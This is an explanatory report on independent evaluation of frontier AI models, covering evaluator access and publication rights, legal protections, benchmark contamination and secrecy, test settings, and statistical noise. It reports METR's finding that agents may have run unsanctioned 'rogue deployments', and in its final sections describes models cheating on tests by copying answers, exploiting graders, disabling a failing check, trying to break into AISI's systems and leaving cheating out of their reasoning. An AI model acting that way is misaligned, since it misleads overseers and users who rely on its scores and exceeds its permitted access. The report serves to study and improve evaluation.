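An evaluator with excellent access may still be unable to share its findings. The table compares OpenAI's contracts as the company described them in 2025, METR's terms for the Frontier Risk Report, and two pilots from November 2026 in which outsiders work inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the pilots.

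| Agreement | Can the company stop the report? | What can it keep out? | What can the evaluator say about the gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | Yes, by refusing written approval | Anything confidential | Little, since the contract terms are confidential too |
| METR with four companies | No | Non-public facts about itself | Whatever METR judges highly relevant to its conclusions |
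| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo has announced no such right | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's 2025 contracts define confidential information broadly enough to include the evaluator's own work and the outputs of unreleased models. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts it published do not restrict it to refusing publication on those grounds. One excerpt does let researchers publish non-commercial results from generally released versions. The power to refuse publication also weakens the reports that do appear as evidence, because readers who see three favourable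 evaluations cannot tell whether another two were blocked.

METR's procedure avoided this problem, at least in principle. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could reveal. METR sent the companies a draft of its public report a week before publication. They could comment, and METR made small corrections, but the companies had no right to approve the text. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not conclude that these deployments could withstand serious efforts to stop them.

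METR acknowledges weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could withdraw silently before it had approved the release of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left. METR sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It says that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected both the design and smaller decisions. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 cannot deal with this kind of pressure, which comes from the hope of future access.

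Industry guidance covers little of this. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is about test quality. OpenAI asks evaluators to state the claim they are testing, describe the system and the budget, and explain how they checked for errors such as contamination. It also offers them reasoning traces where they need them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, divides outside work by purpose. Assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The forum recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary. Neither document sets terms for publication, so a developer could follow both fully and still suppress a report. The forum's minimum is also hard to define in advance, because evaluators often learn which documents they need only after reading others.

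### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Many useful tests come from researchers who have no agreement with the developer. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so researchers who try this could lose their accounts or, in principle, be sued. Drawing on their own experience, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues have described the barriers that company policies create for outside evaluators and proposed changes to let more people take part.

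One remedy is a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends making safe harbours conditional on established good practice, so that they do not protect reckless work. The EU's Code of Practice contains a limited safe harbour. Its signatories agree to give some independent evaluators access to their models after release and not to retaliate against them for testing and publishing, as long as the evaluators respect conditions such as leaving users' private data alone.

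Invited evaluators also need protection. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to rule out retaliatory lawsuits and wants funding that continues after an unflattering report. Someone who runs a public benchmark through a paid account has much less to fear, which is one reason outside scores are far more common than outside tests of safeguards.

### The promises of 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of several companies called for embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter links to statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. Anthropic promised employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz, and on 12 September Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The forum wants evaluators to have the access of a senior employee doing similar risk assessment, including private conversations with staff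 and direct communication with the board. Companies could redact some information before publication, but only temporarily and for reasons such as security or privacy.

OpenAI soon published its own principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of them is time to fix problems before the findings are published. This is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. It makes less sense for an inflated benchmark score, because a delay would only let more customers buy the model based on a wrong number.

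The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November give its four assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of traits such as deception. OpenAI must approve Transluce's team members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce warns that its access is not "employee-level".

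Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). They are right, but its terms are still much better for readers than those of OpenAI's 2025 contracts. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's plan would lead to meaningful oversight.

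Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a more basic objection by asking how anyone can ensure that the results of all this access are useful. For example, an embedded evaluator could search a developer's entire training data with a standard filter, find few matches and wrongly report that the data was clean. Spiesberger and colleagues found that such filters miss most soft contamination.

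Publication terms can also keep results from the public. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive them in full, which may well improve OpenAI's decisions. By contrast, METR's evaluations of downloadable Chinese models needed no special access and produced findings that anyone can check. When a company announces a partnership with an evaluator, readers should therefore ask what the evaluator will be able to publish, including how much of its method.

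### Audits of whole companies

Brundage and colleagues would go further and audit the safety and security of whole companies. An auditor would look at models, computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. The argument for this breadth is that a model can cause harm before its release, and that the danger depends partly on who may use it and who is monitoring it. Apollo Research makes a similar argument for embedding evaluators.

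The proposal has four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a look at risks across the company.
- AAL-3 takes still less for granted, but is not yet feasible.
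- AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible either.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. They want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as one does for American accounting firms. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed. Expiry would suit benchmark scores too, since a company can update a model and leave the launch-day scores on its website.

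Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would gain from such a system, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research. They acknowledge the plan's main weakness, which is that few people can do this work. If demand grows faster than the supply of competent auditors, audits may turn into box-ticking. The plan also concentrates on safety and security, so an auditor could follow it closely without asking how many versions of a model a developer tried before publishing a benchmark score.

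### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to compulsory outside testing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those who sign agree to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already on the market or a search finds nobody qualified. The developer picks the evaluator. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these phrases as matching their own three levels, but the Code does not spell this out.

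California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such document. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that it used none, and a developer that does use them chooses which ones.

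New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the California law, and it also lets the developer decide whether to hire an outside tester and which one to hire. Both laws deal with catastrophic risk, so neither requires a company to let anyone check an ordinary benchmark score.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have outside experts judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) welcomed the bill for creating a market in independent verification. Whether that market works depends on who hires the verifiers. If developers could choose and pay them, developers would have the same power over their verifiers that Indian factories had over their pollution auditors.

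Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The lack of a licence requirement is a concern wherever a developer can pick its evaluator, since nothing would stop it from picking an incompetent one.

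American government testing of models currently depends largely on companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes. Someone who helped set up the American effort in 2023 wrote in Tech Policy Press that its team lacked the money and access to work inside the leading companies, and that this had not changed.

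The White House also has an evaluation framework, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected in August that the government would not reveal which companies it covers, what criteria it uses or which "trusted partners" get early access to models. Keeping some of the tests secret is easy to defend because published questions soon lose their value, but keeping the testers' identities secret is much harder to justify.

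## Choosing test questions that developers cannot train on

An evaluator can publish its questions, keep them secret, replace them on a schedule or generate new ones for each run. Many benchmarks mix these methods. Each method makes some kinds of gaming harder but leaves others possible, and affects how well outsiders can check the evaluator's work.

### Public questions and the story of SWE-bench Verified

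Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, read its questions and report mistakes, but AI developers can also train on it, by accident or on purpose. OpenAI made one public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. The fixes for these problems were already on the public web, in software projects that many AI developers use as training data.

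When OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026, it published examples of contamination. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and fix, including line numbers, from the problem's ID alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI did not publish an overall rate of contamination, so readers cannot tell how many points of a score came from memory.

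OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Others also switched to it, including the Center for AI Safety, which announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track the benchmark.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark too. It published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of software engineers put the number at 249, about a third of the benchmark. OpenAI concluded that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark less than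 five months after making it.

Some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Contamination seems to have been a smaller problem, since OpenAI had found only a few cases in February and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But models can also find answers inside the test itself. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

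OpenAI had a motive to abandon SWE-bench Pro, because its GPT-5.5 trailed Claude Fable 5 on the benchmark by more than 20 points. But a second audit, by the company Datacurve, also found problems. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that the benchmark's automatic graders gave wrong verdicts in about a third of the trials it reviewed. Datacurve had a motive too, because it was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. The tasks are public, so anyone who distrusts both companies can check the claims.

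No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis now combines DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas in its index of coding ability. Epoch AI explains that DeepSWE's makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the software projects concerned. No model could have learned the fixes before the benchmark came out, but later models could because the tasks are now public.

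Makers of public benchmarks can put the files behind a password or add a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers find the files and remove them from training data. These precautions help developers avoid training on the test by accident, but they won't stop anyone from doing it deliberately. They also don't stop a model from looking up the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp had leaked into academic papers and blog posts, where a model searching the web could find them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

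### Secret questions

A developer can't train on questions it never sees. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI, publishes some of its tasks and hides the rest in two sets. According to its testing policy, it tests commercial models on a semi-private set and reserves a private set, which only a few trusted parties can see, for its own competition. It keeps two sets because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer. The semi-private set in ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

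The US standards agency NIST asks developers to bring their models to the questions. In July 2026, NIST (2026) set out its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. Organisations can contribute a dataset that nobody else can obtain and learn how well models do their particular task. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests:

- 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons
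- 10,000 trials on images of human genetic variants
- 3,000 trials on spotting public safety events in images

NIST posts the results of every system it receives and names the organisation that submitted each one, so a developer can't enter ten versions and publish only the best result.

AITE isn't much use to buyers yet. It launched with results for one model, listed only as "Example Model 1", and NIST warns in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new tasks. Participation is voluntary, and companies that guard their best models closely may hesitate to submit them, even though NIST promises to protect them as controlled unclassified information, an official category of sensitive material.

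Developers who know the format of a secret test can still train their models on similar questions. Claude Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3 may be an example. The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nothing shows that Anthropic used the actual tasks. Opus 5 clearly beat Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but only tied with it on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. A general improvement in learning new games should have put Opus 5 ahead on both.

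A secret set can also become too easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best scores on the semi-private set were 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features. Once several models reach 99.9%, the test can no longer distinguish between them, even if no question has leaked.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't look for mistakes. The auditors of SWE-bench Pro could read every public task. If 30% of a secret benchmark were broken, probably only its owner could find out. ARC tries to compensate by publishing its testing software and naming its donors, who include AI companies. A panel of academics reviews its methods, but not each result.

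### How secret questions reach the developer

Most commercial models run on servers that the developer controls, so the evaluator has to send every question there. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) contrasts this with school exams, whose takers remember few of the questions. A server can store the whole test in a single run, and those records could later end up in training data, deliberately or by accident. The evaluator doesn't send the answers, but the developer could pay experts to solve the questions.

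The usual protection is a zero-data-retention agreement, in which the developer promises not to keep what the evaluator sends. ARC requires one from every company whose models it tests, but admits that questions may still leak over time. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms required data retention. This protected the questions but left buyers without an independent score for a leading model.

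Evaluators have to trust a developer's promise not to retain test questions. Bucknall and colleagues doubted that anyone could verify that a developer was following a zero-retention policy. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that the security company Dragos sent nearly two million bait prompts and found three AI providers whose systems had been breached. Thieves tried out stolen cloud-service keys within hours, and zero retention did not hold. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells protection against such leaks, and theft by outsiders is different from a developer training on test questions. But the study shows that a no-retention promise cannot guarantee secrecy.

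ARC also looks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so models normally score higher on them. If that gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. However, the gap also narrows when a model gets close to 100% on both sets, so the check is least useful for the best models.

For outside submissions to ARC-AGI-2, ARC accepts a score only if the two results are within 3 percentage points. That is strict for a set of 120 tasks. If a model can solve half of all such tasks, the standard error of its semi-private score is

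√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points. Unless ARC has matched the two sets very closely, honest submissions will often fail.

Technical protection would reduce the need for trust. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that can see both sides' secrets, though the developer would have to give up some control. Cryptography might one day let a company prove that it isn't logging prompts, but as of 2025 they knew of no work on this. They also discuss secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip whose contents the machine's owner can't read. One early demonstration required the evaluator to learn the model's architecture.

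*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind has since tried running outside tests in a cryptographically secure environment. If evaluators can use this routinely, they will be able to test commercial models on fully private questions. They can already do so with models that anyone can download, by running them on their own computers.

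### Questions replaced on a schedule

A model can't have memorised a question written after it was trained. LiveBench, launched in 2024, therefore regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as mathematics competitions and new papers. SWE-rebench does something similar for programming and reports results by month.

Fresh questions can expose memorisation. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none out of ten recent ones. Developers also use fresh questions. For Astra's launch, OpenAI built a new test of hacking skill, labelled June–August 2026, because it was concerned that the model had already seen the older software flaws in existing tests.

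Replacing test questions doesn't stop developers from training on the retired ones. This may help them a lot, because new competition problems often resemble old ones. Replacement also protects a test only briefly, since a question that is new to today's models may be in the training data of the next ones. An evaluator therefore has to test each model soon after its release or keep writing new questions.

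The work is expensive, and scores from different months are hard to compare because the questions may differ in difficulty. Small question sets also make rankings unreliable. In SWE-rebench's December 2025 results, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 57.6% and the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 56.5%. If a monthly set had 50 problems, that gap would be about half a problem.

An evaluator can publish each set of questions when it retires them, so outsiders can check its work after a delay. This seems the best compromise for most benchmarks that need both secrecy and trust. ARC takes a similar but slower approach, with a new version of ARC-AGI roughly every year.

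### Questions generated for each run

Evaluators can use software to generate a new test from templates each time. For example, a question about the change from a purchase might contain three numbers, each from 2 to 99, which gives 98³, or about 940,000, versions. Memorising the answer to one version doesn't help with the others, but a model that has learned the method can answer them all. Publishing the software lets outsiders inspect it, but it also lets developers generate unlimited practice material. Another limitation is that the approach works only where a program can calculate the right answer, which rules out most of the work that customers care about.

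People can also supply new questions. Visitors to Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, write their own prompts, so a developer can't know the next question. But there is no answer key. Visitors vote for the answer they prefer, so a developer can raise its score by training a model to please them.

### Secret questions with a published design

Truong and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's content, mainly the questions and answers, and publishing its design. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it measures that ability. They compare five tests, including Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards and the SAT, an American college admission exam.

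| Test | Questions | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Secret | Detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Secret, often even after the test | Published protocols and detailed reports, with less information about specific tasks |
| SEAL | Secret | Broad categories public, specifics hidden |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from users | Public voting data and ranking method |
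| HELM | Mostly public | Fully documented |

The SAT comes closest to the ideal of a test whose questions are secret but whose quality outsiders can check. A college can't see next month's questions, but it can read studies of whether high scorers go on to get good grades. Outsiders have to take more on trust with SEAL, because they can't check whether the training data that Scale sells resembles the hidden questions. HELM is easy to check, but its questions can end up in models' training data.

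Truong and colleagues' proposal to publish a test's design but hide its content makes sense for questions and answers, though the published design does show developers what to practise. The proposal is less convincing for scoring. It makes the scoring criteria public but counts the rule that combines individual results into a total as content, which should stay hidden. Truong and colleagues worry that developers will optimise for a known rule, as they can in Chatbot Arena. But a secret rule would let the test's owner change a ranking by giving some questions more weight, without anyone outside knowing. It would be better to publish a rule that is hard to exploit.

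### Why the averaging rule matters

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks in a benchmark a developer would have to train on to bring its model to the top. The answer depends heavily on how the benchmark combines scores. Under a plain average, the developer should start with the tasks where its model has the most room to improve. It needs the smallest number of tasks, *k*, for which

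*G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*ₖ ≥ *m* · Δ

Here *G*₁ is the largest possible gain on any task, *G*₂ is the next largest, and so on. The number of tasks is *m*, and Δ is how far the model's average is behind the leader's.

Suppose model A scores 80% on each of four tasks and 30% on a fifth, while model B scores 70% on each of the four and 25% on the fifth. A averages 70% and B averages 61%, so B needs 45 more points across the five tasks to match A. Training on the fifth task alone could add up to 75 points, raising B's average to 76%.

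Mean win rate is harder to exploit. It is the share of models that a model equals or beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. If B trained on the fifth task, it would beat A there but still lose on the other four. Winning a task by 70 points counts no more than winning it by one, so B would have to train on three tasks to overtake A.

Gordienko and colleagues found the same pattern in real results. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks and scores for 4,507 models, the median model would have to train on 13 tasks to come first if models were ranked by average score, and on 22 if they were ranked by mean win rate. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, it would have to train on 16 and 44.5 subjects, respectively. Ranking by median score instead of the average raised the number to 23 on MMLU but lowered it to 12 on BIG-Bench Hard.

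These numbers are based on the assumptions that the developer picks the best possible tasks, that training on a task produces a perfect score, that the model's other scores stay the same, and that rivals don't respond. In practice, training on leaked questions may bring smaller gains and even harm other abilities, so a developer would probably need more tasks.

The median model is also a poor guide to the developers with the most to gain, whose models are already near the top. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could each reach first place under a plain average by training on five subjects, compared with one (5%) under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares were 0.98% and 0.49%. Mean win rate still resists gaming better, but there is little evidence about leading models.

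When models are ranked by mean win rate, finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is, in general, a very hard computing problem. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, since Gordienko and colleagues solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks with standard software.

Mean win rate also has drawbacks. A model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison, and small differences in scores can change the ranking. For these reasons HELM, which had used mean win rate, chose a plain average for a new leaderboard in 2025. An evaluator could publish both. If a model ranks much higher on the average than on win rate, a few unusually high scores may be responsible, and the evaluator can check those tasks first. The model may be especially good at those tasks, or it may have seen the questions in training.

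## Running the test and reporting the score

Once an evaluator has its questions, it must decide how to put them to the model. These decisions can change a score by more than the gap between rival models, as happened with GPT-6 Astra, whose two ARC-AGI-3 results differed by 37 points.

### Six settings to fix

Readers can compare two scores only if six settings match, or if they know how the settings differ:

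- the model version, including which company hosts it, since hosts can run the same model with less room for text or with its numbers stored less precisely
- the prompt, meaning the instructions that come with each task
- the tools, such as web search or the ability to run code
- the budget of time and tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes)
- the number of attempts, and the rule for combining them
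- the grader, which may be a program, a person or another AI model

Tools can affect a score more than the model does. In *Search-Time Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested search agents made by Perplexity. One of them, Sonar Deep Research, scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with web search as without it.

The token budget also has a large effect on performance. In a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of hacking skill, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so that result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

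A model's score depends on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly and gets five attempts at each. Its average score is 60%. If one correct answer in five is enough, it scores 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If it needs at least three, it scores 68%, and if it needs all five, it scores 0.6⁵, or 8%. All of these scores are correct, but a programmer who can check answers automatically may care most about the 99%, while someone who can't should look at the 8%.

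Changing the grading can affect the score just as much. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a person. GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours at first, but it fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

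### How the SWE-bench set-ups drifted apart

Even apart from contamination problems, published scores on SWE-bench Verified were hard to compare because the test settings changed between models. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and switched off written reasoning. It seems to have kept this set-up for Opus 4.5, averaging five runs. For Opus 4.6 it switched reasoning on and averaged 25 runs. For Opus 4.7 it went back to five runs, at maximum reasoning effort. A comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 therefore mixes a change of model with a change of settings.

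OpenAI was more consistent: from o3-mini until it retired the benchmark, it used 477 of the problems and, where it described its method, averaged four runs. But its scores were never strictly comparable with Anthropic's. A model that solved 382 of the 477 problems would score 80.1%. On all 500, the same model would score between 76.4%, if it failed the other 23, and 81.0%, if it solved them all.

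A company that leaves out some of a benchmark's problems is not necessarily gaming it. Epoch AI also drops the few problems that it could not validate. Companies also rush launches, and one may average five runs because technical faults spoiled the others. These are good reasons for an unusual set-up, but the company should still describe it in the table that reports the score.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, OpenAI scored the most common of 64 answers to each question for o1, and the most common of 8 for o3. By GPT-5, it had apparently stopped pooling answers and started letting the model use tools. OpenAI warned in a footnote against directly comparing scores achieved with and without tools.

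### One harness for all, or the best for each

Running every model in the same harness removes most of these differences, but it may understate what some models can do. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's hacking tests when the harness used compaction, which condenses the earlier parts of a long run so that the model keeps the information it needs. A shared harness without compaction would have given it a lower score.

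An evaluator can instead tune the harness for each model, but then it has to decide how much work to put into each one. A model that gets two weeks of tuning has an advantage over one that gets an afternoon. An evaluator could favour a model this way without noticing, because its staff know that model better.

OpenAI suggests that evaluators choose the harness to fit the claim they are testing. To compare models, they should use a shared harness or a small set fixed in advance. To find out how much a model can do, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might plausibly build. To test safeguards, they should use the set-up a determined attacker would use. This sensible approach would settle many arguments about whether a test was fair.

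OpenAI's choice of shared harness is less neutral. The company suggests its own Codex as an example for comparing coding agents, and asks evaluators to run OpenAI models in Codex at least as a baseline. Part of Codex is open source, so outsiders can inspect that part, but OpenAI's models have probably had more training with Codex than rival models have. METR reuses a few general harnesses. When it changed its tasks and software, it retested models with the new set-up so that readers would not mistake a change in the measurement for a change in the models.

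Governments' evaluation institutes have also agreed on some advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a paper from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that they completed in July 2026. It recommends always grading every model the same way. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do, because a prompt that confuses a model reveals little about its ability.

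Evaluators who tune should use different questions for tuning and for the final score. As a starting point, the network suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It describes failing to separate the two sets as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result on the same questions is partly reporting luck, as is a developer who publishes the best of ten versions of a model.

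When money allows, the best solution is probably to run each model in both a shared harness and its developer's own, and publish both scores. Customers could also use the gap between the scores to estimate how much performance they might lose by putting the model into their own software.

### How much of a lead is luck

Even if every setting matches, a small lead may mean nothing. GPQA Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 questions. For a model that scores 85%, the standard error is

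√(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the model's score on a very large set of similar questions could plausibly be anything from 80% to 90%. This calculation treats the 198 questions as a sample from a larger pool, which is the right approach for customers, since they will ask the model other questions.

If readers know only the total scores of two such models, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, and a lead has to reach about 7 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. They can do better with results for each question. Both models face the same questions, so only those where one is right and the other wrong affect the lead. Suppose that model A alone gets 12 questions right and model B alone gets 6. A leads by 6 questions, or 3 points, and the standard error is roughly

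√(12 + 6) / 198 ≈ 0.021

so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −1 to 7 points. B could still be the better model. Evaluators who publish only totals prevent readers from making this more precise comparison.

Repeating the test averages out a model's inconsistency, but not the luck of which questions are in the set. If each accounted for half of the variance in the GPQA example, averaging five runs would reduce the standard error from 2.5 points to 2.0, and averaging 25 would reduce it only to 1.8. Narrowing the confidence interval to one point either way in a single run would take about 4,900 questions.

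Following the network's advice on tuning makes the score less precise on a small benchmark. If an evaluator keeps a quarter of GPQA Diamond, about 50 questions, for the final score, the interval doubles to 10 points either way. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and on small benchmarks evaluators would often do better to tune on questions from outside the benchmark.

### Models that cheat

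Some errors come from the model's own behaviour. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched records of its past tests and found models that had passed tasks without doing what the tasks were meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman, who described the review in late 2025, call this cheating even if the model broke no stated rule, because the score is still misleading.

Some models found the answers. CAISI describes how GPT-5, working on a hacking puzzle, downloaded an online walkthrough and searched it for the secret string it had to submit. OpenAI's o3, asked to fix a bug in a public software project, looked up the latest version of the code, which already contained the fix.

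Others exploited the grader. GPT-4o had to use a particular security flaw to make a server stop responding. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader checked only whether the server had gone down. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had to repair code in which an internal check was failing, but it disabled the check instead.

Successful cheating was mostly rare. Hamin and Edelman give these minimum rates:

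| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Exploited the grader | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Exploited the grader | 4.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two rates together come to one or two problems in 500, far less than the sampling error. But these rates are averages over several models. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 problems by gaming the tests, which is worth a full percentage point, and found no such cases for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The higher rate on CVE-Bench came partly from a few badly protected tasks. The benchmark had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes.

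These models were from 2025 or earlier, and METR's correction to GPT-5.4's time horizon suggests that the problem has since become more serious. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AISI, reports that every model checked attempted to cheat in the institute's hacking tests. Its figures are not comparable with CAISI's, because AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes, which are much rarer. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's own systems.

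It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no such trend. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models tasks designed to be impossible and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings could be right, since cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task, and capability may have more effect on cheating in such tasks.

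Evaluators can't determine whether a model cheated just by asking it. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong in less than half of cases, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

### What the 15% figure measures

The same NIST page cites a Scale AI finding that blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, reduced performance by about 15%. The original study supports a much narrower claim than this figure suggests on its own. It does not show that search agents owe a large part of their scores to copied answers.

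Han and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, checked which pages Perplexity's three agents had opened during the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents found copies of the benchmark on Hugging Face, complete with answers, for about 3.4% of the questions. The 15% drop applies only to questions where this had happened. If it means 15 percentage points, the loss over the whole exam is

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5

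or half a point. Han and colleagues themselves call the overall drop modest. They add that small leaks can still matter at the top of a ranking, where OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points.

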